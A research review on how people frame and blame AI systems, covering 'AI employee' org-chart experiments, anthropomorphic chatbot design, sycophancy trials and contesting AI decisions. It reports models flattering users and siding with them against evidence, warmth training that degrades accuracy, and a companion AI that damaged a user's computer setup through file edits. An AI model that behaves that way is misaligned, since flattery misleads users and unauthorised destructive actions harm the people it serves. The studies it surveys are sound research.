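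The philosopher John Danaher calls this problem a retribution gap, in which people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer and the AI is not a suitable one. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, worry about a related "satisfaction gap". Even if a court punishes the right company, the tenant may still feel wronged because nothing happened to the AI that cost her the money. The paper describes an experiment in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of some money. People gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

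Nobody has measured how large the satisfaction gap is, and it may be small. Lima and colleagues asked participants about their wish for punishment right after describing a harm, when that wish is likely to be strongest. Some scholars think people can control their retributive feelings. The tenant might also be content with an apology and 1,000 from the charity. Whether the law would make anyone pay is a separate question.

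### Which way does the blame move?

How an AI affects the blame a person gets depends most on what the AI replaced. Suppose people would hold the caseworker 95% responsible if she had worked out the figure with a calculator, 50% if she had done it with a colleague and 60% if she had done it with an AI. Her share of the blame would fall by 35 points if the AI replaced the calculator, but rise by 10 if it replaced the colleague. These invented numbers show how Longin's drivers could be blamed somewhat less when an AI was involved, while Nyilasy's bank employees were blamed more.

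Leib and colleagues compared AI advice with both human advice and no advice in one experiment. Selfish advice from an AI reduced blame compared with no advice, and reduced it as much as a human's advice did. So the extra blame for working with an AI instead of a person may disappear when the AI only gives advice, or when blaming someone costs money. Their experiment differed from the lending ones in both respects, so it can't show which matters.

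How autonomous an AI seems probably also affects how responsible people hold it. Lima and colleagues told some participants that the AI, robot or human was completely autonomous and others that a human supervised it. People held the autonomous ones more responsible. This is better causal evidence than the autonomy sliders provide, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but the effect was small. There is weaker evidence that seeing a mind in the AI matters. In Epstein and colleagues' study, participants who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible. They also held the technologist and the people whose work had trained the algorithm more responsible, so they weren't simply shifting blame from those people to the AI.

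People also can't blame someone they haven't thought of. Early coverage of Three Mile Island focused mostly on the operators. If the charity investigates only whether the caseworker or the AI got the figure wrong, nobody will ask why it bought the software or how long it gave her to check each case.

A proper test of the crumple zone would vary the caseworker's time and authority. One group could read that she had an hour for each claim and could freely overrule the AI, and another that she had two minutes and a manager who expected her to follow it. If both groups blamed her equally, people would be ignoring how little control she had. Nyilasy and colleagues propose something similar, and suspect that people might shift blame back toward the AI when they learn that procedure restricted what the human could do.

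## What changes when an organisation treats AI as an employee?

Most managers check a document about equally well whether they think it came from an AI employee or an AI tool. But in companies that already list AI agents as staff, calling the AI an "employee" seems to make managers miss more errors, ask for more second reviews and take less responsibility. That finding comes from one part of one experiment, so it is less certain than much of the coverage suggests.

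### AI agents with job titles

Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Emma Wiles of Boston University came across the practice at a conference, where two human resources executives said that treating agents like real employees increased productivity. An "AI employee" often runs on the same software as an AI tool but has a different formal position, which may include set tasks, access to data and some authority to act. An agent in a finance department might match invoices to purchase orders and chase missing paperwork, while a human manager approves every payment.

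In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Some companies presented AI as both a teammate and a tool. Among managers whose companies had AI on the chart, 51% said the company presented it as a teammate and 76% said as a tool. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, so these figures may not hold for companies in general.

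In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", then withdrew some of their "rights" after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). But Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluation, partly because this helps staff understand what the agents contribute.

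### The same documents from three authors

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues gave some of the same managers 20 minutes to check five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or a human employee called Alex who reported to them. The analysis covers 813 managers.

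The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the manager flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a budget contains ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly, her precision is 0.67, her recall is 0.4 and her F1 score is 0.5. Missed errors and false alarms both lower the F1 score.

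Managers could also ask for another reviewer. The researchers expected most managers to do so when nothing was at stake (and almost all did), so they added a second version with a stake. In that version, managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI and the organisation's leaders.

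Across all the managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool label, and the estimated effect of the employee label was a drop of only 0.003. The results looked different when the researchers separated managers by whether their company already had AI on its chart. (The F1 score is multiplied by 100 here.)

| Outcome | AI not on chart: average with tool label | Change with AI employee label | AI on chart: average with tool label | Change with AI employee label |
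|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 49 | +1.5 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Where AI was on the organisation chart, calling it an employee lowered the error-detection score by about 16% and increased requests for a second review by about 44%.

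These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked preliminary. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes the July version, which has the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and gives the same 16% for the same group.

The label also changed what managers said, but not how most of them worked. Across all companies, reading about ALEX-3 raised the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to 69%.

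### Why the result needs replication

The group with AI on the chart was small. If it made up about 23% of the 813 managers, as in the survey, only about 60 people in that group saw each label. In groups of that size, a few unusually careful or careless people can move the average a lot, and effects that reach statistical significance tend to be overestimates.

Testing more subgroups also makes a false positive more likely. Someone who splits a sample by ten unrelated traits and tests each at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. The researchers registered their outcomes in advance, but the public part of the registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention dividing managers by their company's chart, and the full analysis plan is not public. The result deserves more confidence if the plan included that division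 than if the researchers added it after seeing the data.

The statistical evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of company is also uneven. It is strong for second reviews (p < 0.01) and moderate for the F1 score (p < 0.05), but the contrast in responsibility is significant only at the 10% level. To get more precise estimates, the researchers assumed that the human employee label had the same effect in both kinds of company. Judging from the averages in the draft, directly comparing the tool and AI employee groups would give a smaller drop in F1, perhaps 5 points instead of 7.

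Even if the effect is real, the chart may not cause it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but companies chose whether to put AI on the chart. Those that did were larger, and more of their respondents were in the lower ranks of management. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily AI use could account for the pattern, and none reproduced the whole pattern. Part of it did appear in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, where managers gave the AI about 5.5 points more responsibility when it was labelled an employee than when it was labelled a tool.

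Some summaries leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but omits that the average manager's performance did not change. Rogelberg reports that the AI employee label also made people more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how their company would use AI. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on job worries, and lower trust was only correlated with how leaders presented AI. Leaders who call AI a teammate may do other things that reduce trust.

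### Supervising someone who can't be sanctioned

Wiles explains the effect to HRD using the example of a spreadsheet. If you make a mistake in a spreadsheet, you think of it as your own, but if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, you may come to think that Steve made it. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

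The managers who read about Alex, the human employee, were also supervising someone else's work, yet they caught about as many errors as managers with the tool label, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as something new, neither a tool nor a human subordinate. A manager can hand it work as she would to a person, but nobody can discipline it or withhold its bonus. The researchers call the result an accountability wedge, in which people hold the AI partly responsible although only humans and organisations can answer for the outcome. If the housing charity's caseworker thinks the AI is 27% responsible for a bad valuation, the charity still has to answer to the tenant for all of it.

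The descriptions differed in other ways that might matter. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which is a fair reason to check its work less. But managers in every kind of company read the same descriptions, so these differences don't explain why only some of them reacted. Nor did the label make managers more confident in signing off the documents, as it might have if they simply thought ALEX-3 was good at the job.

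Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers were shifting responsibility to colleagues and creating work for them. Asking for help did create extra work, but it was often the right decision. Managers in companies with AI on the organisation chart caught only about 37% of the errors when the AI was labelled a tool and 30% when it was labelled an employee, so most of them would probably have benefited from a second review. Those who read about ALEX-3 were also better at asking for help when they had done badly and not asking when they had done well.

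A rough calculation suggests that the finished documents would be about equally accurate under either label, but the company would pay for many more reviews under the employee label. The calculation assumes that every second reviewer catches 37% of the errors, independently of the first. Under the employee label, two reviewers would together catch 1 − 0.70 × 0.63, or about 56%. Since 72% of managers ask for a second review and the rest catch 30% on their own, the overall share caught is about 49%. Under the tool label, two reviewers would catch about 60%, but only half of managers ask for a second review, so the overall share is also about 49%. In practice, the second reviewer might also be less careful, knowing that a colleague had already checked the document.

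### Do people make less effort with a teammate?

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task because others share it. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two experiments, each with 400 people, that tested whether calling an AI a teammate instead of a tool causes social loafing. The first used a venture capital screening task and also tested whether the effect depended on how subjective the task was. The second used content moderation and varied accountability as well as the label, to see whether an organisation could counteract any loafing.

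According to the dataset's title and description, the teammate label increased loafing in both experiments. But the description does not report effect sizes or whether greater accountability restored people's effort, which an employer would most want to know.

People can loaf without noticing it. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment in which people searched images for defects, alone or in a team with a robot. Those working with the robot found about three in five defects, compared with about four in five for those working alone, although they searched for about as long and looked at nearly as much of each image. Both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Those working with the robot may have been looking without paying full attention, which a record of time spent would not show.

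Working with AI doesn't always have this result. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks studied 28 people who brainstormed in groups of four with an LLM chatbot. Some left the effort to the AI, but most used it to extend their own ideas. People may loaf less when brainstorming than when checking work, because they can see what they have contributed, whereas nobody sees an error that a reviewer missed, but a study of seven groups can't establish this.

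### More responsibility or less?

Where AI was on the organisation chart, managers took less responsibility for an AI employee's work than for an AI tool's. In Nyilasy and colleagues' bank experiments, people held an employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human. These findings are compatible because the first compares an AI employee with an AI tool, while the second compares an AI with a human colleague. Giving an AI tool a job title can therefore lower a manager's share of the responsibility, even if replacing her human colleague with an AI would raise it.

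Wiles and colleagues' experiment included a human employee, so it can partly test this explanation. Where AI was not on the chart, managers took about 4 points more responsibility for ALEX-3's documents than for Alex's. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one could easily be chance. Where AI was on the chart, managers took about 6 points less responsibility for ALEX-3's documents than for Alex's. That estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, the choice of comparison does not explain everything.

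Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people blame the human because they expect AI to have a restricted role at work, with a person in control. Giving an AI a job title and its own authority may weaken that expectation, which is why putting it on an organisation chart might reverse the effect. The two studies also used different questions. The bank participants had read that a mistake had occurred and could blame only the two team members, while Wiles and colleagues' managers judged documents they had just checked and could also assign responsibility to their team or leaders.

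### Named owners and review standards

Wiles told HRD that a person should own every agent and be held responsible if it does something wrong. Naming an owner is meant to close the accountability wedge, because the manager knows in advance that she can't shift part of the responsibility to ALEX-3. Fuller also wants explicit accountability, so his advice is closer to Wiles's than the argument over the word "employee" suggests. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* describes a related proposal for "agent managers", who would set performance measures for agents, monitor their output and audit their decisions.

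The March draft also recommends minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions, and procedures that stop a second review from replacing a careful first one. The housing charity could require the caseworker to compare the AI's valuation with the tenant's documents and write down her own estimate before asking a colleague to look. It would also have to give her enough time. To finish all five documents, the managers in the experiment could spend an average of only four minutes on each.

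Wiles and colleagues recommended both remedies but tested neither. Nosratabadi's second experiment did vary accountability, but its description doesn't report whether that helped. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. People who wrote code with an AI and a human partner felt more responsible for how they used the AI and relied less on its code, especially when both partners could see the prompts and replies. One participant didn't want to look bad by depending on AI in front of another person. But using less AI code doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, and the people working with the robot also felt responsible while missing more defects. A trial of named owners would therefore need to count the errors they catch as well as ask how responsible they feel.

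Naming an owner can also be unfair. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has passed to an AI. An owner who can't pause or overrule the agent would take the blame for something they barely control, much like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones. If the charity makes the caseworker answer for its AI, it should also let her reject the AI's valuations without asking permission.

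## Which features of design and conversation push users toward one frame?

The way an AI writes makes it seem human more than a name or photograph does, and its agreement makes people feel understood. Both push users toward the companion frame, but it is less clear that they change what people do. Most experiments measured impressions and intentions, and those that measured choices found weaker effects than many experts expect.

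People see a label or an introductory video once, before they start. The features in this section are part of the conversation or the software, so people can encounter them again with every reply.

### Names, pronouns and claims to feelings

Fluent language alone may lead users to see a mind in an AI. Until recently, only people could keep up a varied conversation, so we are used to treating that ability as evidence of a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They argue that it may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer.

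Some wording strengthens the impression. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 chatbot outputs from news articles, social media posts and research papers, and sorted the human-sounding wording into 19 types. Some of their examples appear below, matched to the frame that each seems to favour. (The matching is not part of their taxonomy.)

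| What the wording suggests | Example | Frame it seems to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | "Please don't hate me" (Bing Chat) | Companion |
| A relationship | "Thank you, friend" (LaMDA) | Companion |
| Limited knowledge | "I am not quite sure" (Character.ai) | Advisor |
| Unlimited knowledge | "I am Bing, and I know everything" (Bing Chat) | Oracle |
| A moral opinion | "the death penalty is a deeply flawed and unjust punishment" (ChatGPT) | Advocate |

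A reply that contains only the spreadsheet formula favours the tool frame by leaving all of this out. Wording can also suggest who is responsible. One Meta AI reply read "My previous response was an error on my part", which sounds like a person accepting blame, although software can't be held accountable.

DeVrio and colleagues describe wording but did not test its effects. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) did, in an experiment that gave an AI agent a human or machine name, a human or machine picture, and a human-like or machine-like writing style, in all eight combinations. The agent seemed most human when all three were human. Writing style mattered most, since an agent with a human name ("David") and photograph but machine-like writing seemed no more human than one that was machine-like throughout.

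First-person pronouns are harder to assess because chatbots use them so often. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues found them in more than half of the messages from each of the four models they tested. None of these experiments varied pronouns alone, so they don't show whether replacing "I think" with "the evidence suggests" would change how people see an AI.

### Do people trust a more human chatbot?

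People who find a chatbot more human do not necessarily trust it more. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk briefly with a chatbot, then asked what had made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

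The researchers then built those features into a chatbot and tested it on 2,400 people in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied the speed and length of its replies, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version was factual, quick and consistent.

People rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 points more human than the comparison version on a five-point scale, and they sent it more messages. But in a game with real payoffs, where they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, they gave both versions about the same number. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

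The human-like version did not seem more intelligent or competent, which may be why people did not trust it more. This fits the Theta experiment, where only people's perception of LLMs' capacity to think predicted agreement. However, the conversations lasted about four minutes and covered everyday subjects such as food. People might respond differently to a warm chatbot when asking about a medical symptom.

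The effect may also differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. Brazilian participants reported more trust in a more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the human-like versions. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these results are suggestive at best.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that voice might have a stronger effect than text. Voice plausibly favours the companion frame, but neither the four-week ChatGPT trial nor Longin and colleagues' driving experiment measured whether people follow spoken advice more than written advice.

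### Stated confidence and doubt

A confident answer pushes users toward the oracle frame because it gives them no reason to look further. If the tenant's chatbot says a tribunal would award 3,100, she may take the figure as settled. If it says that awards vary and that it isn't sure about hers, it sounds more like an advisor, and she has a reason to ask someone else.

LLMs have tended to answer confidently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers, though the models it tested are now old. Cheng and colleagues describe a related tendency in their more recent work on oracle questions. When a question leaves out something important, a person would often ask about it, but an LLM tends to make an assumption and answer anyway. The tenant might never learn that her figure was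 based on the boiler being broken for three months instead of one.

DeVrio and colleagues point out that first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I don't know", can warn people that an answer may be wrong, but such phrases also make the AI seem more human, like someone who judges their own limits well. A user could then conclude that whatever the AI says without hedging must be reliable.

That conclusion is only safe if the AI hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it hedges on 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, two in three hedged answers are wrong, compared with about one in twenty unhedged answers. Someone who checks the hedged answers will catch most of the errors. But if it hedges on a fifth of its answers whether or not they are right, hedged and unhedged answers are both wrong 20% of the time. The AI will still sound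 like a careful advisor, but its hedges won't help users decide which answers to check.

### Warmth and agreement

Chatbots often combine warmth with sycophancy, whereas a warm friend can still disagree with you. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster did behave badly, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

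The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

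| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Effect of sycophancy on willingness to repair | −28% | −10% |

The 10% drop is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The study recorded stated intentions and did not check whether people apologised.

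Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a larger version of the research in *Science*, with 2,405 people in three experiments. According to The Decoder, giving the AI a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used the same sycophantic chatbot with different banners or none. One banner warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, however, warnings roughly halved the effect of political persuasion. People may find it easier to resist an AI that argues against them than one that tells them they are right.

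These findings depend heavily on what the sycophantic AI is compared with. In the real conflicts, the researchers had told the other AI to disapprove of what the participant had done, so some of the 10% gap may come from that AI making people more willing to apologise. A separate experiment with 1,099 people compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

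*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the common fear. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without AI.

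The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, users who leaned toward giving a little and those who leaned toward giving a lot ended up closer together than the same two groups did when deciding alone, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the tasks. Entrenchment would have widened the gap, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected.

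Even a biased chatbot mentions some facts and counterarguments that people had not considered. The ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A sycophantic AI is in effect an advocate for whatever the user already thinks, and users may expect its flattery and allow for it, much as the tenant should discount the landlord's chatbot. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less. The more sycophantic version weakened the effect but did not push people significantly further apart than having no AI.

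Both sets of results may be right, because the decisions differ. The economic tasks came with a full description, so the chatbot could add something useful. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the user has more to lose by being wrong than when dividing money with a stranger. But this experiment contradicts the claim that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot makes people's decisions more extreme in general.

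### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

Sycophancy has a clearer effect on how people see their relationship with the AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. (The 1,015 people whose oracle questions Cheng and colleagues counted appear to be those who had an AI in this trial.)

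The sycophantic AI made people feel more understood than the neutral one did and more inclined to act on its advice, but no more certain of their own views. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a smaller margin than with the neutral AI. The gap between how understood they felt by other people and by the AI was 0.56 points with the neutral AI and 0.13 with the sycophantic one.

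They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends, since satisfaction fell most where the AI came close to matching those friends. This analysis is correlational, so it can't rule out other explanations.

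These results show a move toward the companion frame. In an earlier part of the research, people said they wanted emotional support from those close to them much more than from AI. The sycophantic AI then provided that support, but it was no better than the neutral AI at giving practical advice or new perspectives. Participants' intention to act on its advice also rose. This was the trial's closest measure of deference, but nobody checked whether they followed through.

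When 500 people tried three unlabeled versions of an AI chatbot, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. Those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. People seemed to be choosing between a companion and an advisor, even though all three versions had the same instructions on tone.

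People may want only so much agreement from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed a more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. They also sent standard messages to 102 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that models had not become more sycophantic over time. Companies may already be close to the level of sycophancy that most users like.

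Developers who want a warm chatbot may get a sycophantic one by accident. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained to reply with empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend. The instructions for these warmer replies said to keep every factual detail unchanged, but the trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. This is a change in the AI rather than in its users, but it makes the companion frame riskier because, if people do follow a warm chatbot more readily, they will be following one that is wrong more often.

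### Memory and unprompted messages

The same software can produce an assistant or a companion, depending on how someone sets it up. *A Life of Its Own* examines the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both kinds kept memories, ran in the background and sent messages without being asked, but used these mechanisms differently.

| Mechanism | In a companion | In an assistant |
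|---|---|---|
| Memory | Miru stores the model's impressions of the user's emotional triggers and of how the relationship has developed | GAIA stores what the user has stated and leaves out the assistant's guesses |
| Background activity | pulse saves a note about how the AI spent the afternoon | Sentient merges duplicate records and resolves contradictions |
| Unprompted messages | Miru treats a long silence as a reason to send a greeting | GAIA sends explicit reminders and follows up on tracked tasks |
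| Response to a refusal | Miru adds the user's reaction to its record of the relationship | Leon makes similar suggestions less often |

If the tenant ignores both kinds of software for an afternoon, the assistant may tidy its notes on her claim. The companion may write a diary entry and mention it that evening, as if it had had a day of its own. Technically, both have done much the same thing, since in each case a timer started the model and the software saved the result.

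Users can easily judge an assistant's unprompted messages, such as a reminder about a tribunal deadline, by whether they are useful. A message that reads "thinking of you" has no task behind it, so turning such messages off can feel like rejecting someone. In one companion add-on, sending a message is the default, and the model has to produce a specific marker to stay silent. Anything else it writes goes straight to the user's phone.

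The two groups overlap. One companion, N.E.K.O, records the user's corrections, and Sentient stores facts about the user's health and relationships. The researchers did not run any of the software, so they can describe what it is set up to do but not how users react.

In interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine described the AI as a romantic partner. One woman had set hers to start up on a schedule, and it once used that time to look up a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She was touched, even though she knew a timer had started it, because she felt the AI had decided for itself what to do next. Explaining the mechanism to her would not have made her see the AI as a tool again, since she had built that mechanism herself.

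In the interviews, one woman deferred to her companion by deleting a large part of the instructions she had written for it after it objected that they were too controlling. Another, despite feeling close to her companion, took away its permission to edit files, but only after it had damaged the setup on her computer. These women had chosen to build companions, so the interviews can't show whether memory or unprompted messages would turn an ordinary user's assistant into one.

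People can also feel increasingly understood by an AI that has no memory of them. In the three-week trial, the chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations, yet people felt more understood as the weeks went by, especially by the sycophantic AI. Memory might strengthen that feeling.

### How the frame changes during a conversation

A conversation that begins with a practical question can become more personal as it goes on, and tests of only an AI's first reply will miss this. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had an LLM play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. Other LLMs checked the replies for human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second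 reply or later.

This doesn't show that the models became more human-like as they went on. If a behaviour turned up at random in 10% of replies, it would have a 10% chance of appearing in the first reply and a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five. About three quarters of its first appearances would then come after the first reply, because four of the five replies are later ones.

A reply was more likely than usual to contain a human-like behaviour if the previous reply had contained one, and this result is better evidence of a change. An LLM bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a claim to have felt anxious at parties could lead to more such claims. The subject may also explain part of this pattern, since empathy suits every reply in a conversation about loneliness. The models produced the most human-like behaviour in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and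 less in those about planning a trip or a career.

In a test with 1,101 people, those who talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a model told to behave in human-like ways rated its human-likeness 4 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for a model told not to. They also more often described it in language that would suit a person. The researchers did not test whether people took the model's advice.

A user's frame can change without anyone deciding to change it. The tenant asks how to word a complaint, mentions that she has been sleeping badly, and gets a sympathetic reply. She then writes about her sleep, and the AI replies more warmly still. By the time she asks whether to accept the landlord's offer, she may see the AI as a companion. The evidence supports the early steps better than the last one, because it covers only five turns, too few to show how a long conversation develops.

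### The case for human-like design

Human-like design makes an AI easier to use because people already know how to talk to each other and don't have to learn commands. Most also seem to like it. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76% said they would prefer future AI systems to be more human-like than the one they had just used. People who lack someone to talk to may value a patient, sympathetic reply even if they know no one is behind it. Participants in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than to the others.

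An encouraging AI can also help people work together. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 905 people worked on short tasks in groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AIs. Supportive AIs improved the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. AIs that kept challenging people lowered it and made members feel less safe speaking up. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AIs, so the effect came from how the AIs behaved and didn't require anyone to adopt a frame for AI. The risk is that people can't discount the influence of an AI they haven't noticed.

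The harms found so far come more from chatbots agreeing with users and losing accuracy than from their human-like style. A name and a friendly tone did not make people entrust more money to a chatbot, and a machine-like tone did not protect them from a sycophantic one. Requiring chatbots to sound mechanical would therefore give up the benefits of a human-like manner without solving the main problem. It would be better to keep that manner and test whether a user's mood changes the chatbot's judgment, for example by giving it the same weak legal claim from a cheerful tenant and from a distressed one and checking that both get the same assessment. The results on warmth training suggest that many models would fail unless their developers tested for this.

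## When do people contest an AI's output?

To contest an AI's output, people have to notice that it may be wrong, feel entitled to object, know whom to address and expect an objection to achieve something. If any of these is missing, they may not object. Much of the research is about whether people notice possible errors or find a decision fair, so there is less evidence on how often they object.

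### Four steps to a challenge

Suppose the tenant applies for a job, and the employer's software rejects her before anyone reads her application because it overlooked two years of experience that she had laid out in an unusual way on her CV. To contest the decision, she first has to suspect a mistake, which is hard if the email says only that other candidates were stronger. Then she has to think that rejected applicants are allowed to object, find out who handles objections, and believe that someone will look again.

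Of 100 job applicants wrongly rejected by software, 10 would appeal if half suspected a mistake, half of those felt entitled to object, four in five of those found the right address, and half of those thought an appeal was worth the trouble. A more informative rejection email that led 80 to suspect a mistake would raise the number of appeals to 16. But if the employer had no address for objections, nobody would appeal, however many suspected a mistake.

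The way people see an AI could help or hinder some of these steps:

| Frame | Likely to help | Likely to hinder | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Feeling entitled: nobody offends a tool by rejecting its result | Noticing: people rarely check a plausible result | Noticing: the tool video made people no more sensitive to contradictions |
| Advisor | Feeling entitled: people expect to ask for reasons or a second opinion | Noticing, if the advice sounds professional | Overruling: people often changed or ignored an AI advisor's trading offers, but the study did not vary the frame alone |
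| Advocate | Noticing a slant, if the AI works for the other side | Noticing poor work, if the AI works for the user | Both: people argued back more after learning a chatbot's aim, but rated a weaker agent's deals as equally fair |
| Oracle | Nothing obvious | Feeling entitled, and finding anything to dispute in a bare verdict | Neither directly: records show little pushback in the worst cases, partly because of how researchers selected them |
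| Companion | Knowing whom to address, when a company changes the companion | Feeling entitled: disagreeing may seem unkind | Neither directly: users' protests show that they blamed the company, but not whether they contradict the companion |

These results come from separate studies with different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the frames. Other information also affects whether people notice problems. Learning how an LLM produces text made people warier of self-contradictory answers. In companies with AI on the organisation chart, managers missed more errors in documents they thought an AI "employee" had written.

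Whether an objection gets a result depends more on who runs the AI than on how people see it. An employer using AI may not reply to an objection at all, whereas a chatbot nearly always replies and may give way too easily. Claude, for example, was sycophantic twice as often in guidance conversations where the user pushed back.

### Ignoring an answer and appealing a decision

The tenant can ignore a chatbot's advice if she dislikes it, but ignoring a rejection from an employer's software won't get her the job. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, describe a job applicant's options using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. Asking for a human evaluation from the start is a form of exit from the automated process, while appealing its decision is a form of voice.

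Ordinary chatbot users may have little reason to complain because they can easily leave. Low reliance is therefore a poor measure of contestation. Suppose two groups of 100 people receive the same wrong answer, and 30 people in each group reject it. In the first group, all 30 look elsewhere without reporting the mistake, while in the second, 20 of them report it. Reliance is 70% in both groups, but only the second group gives the company a reason to correct the answer for everyone else.

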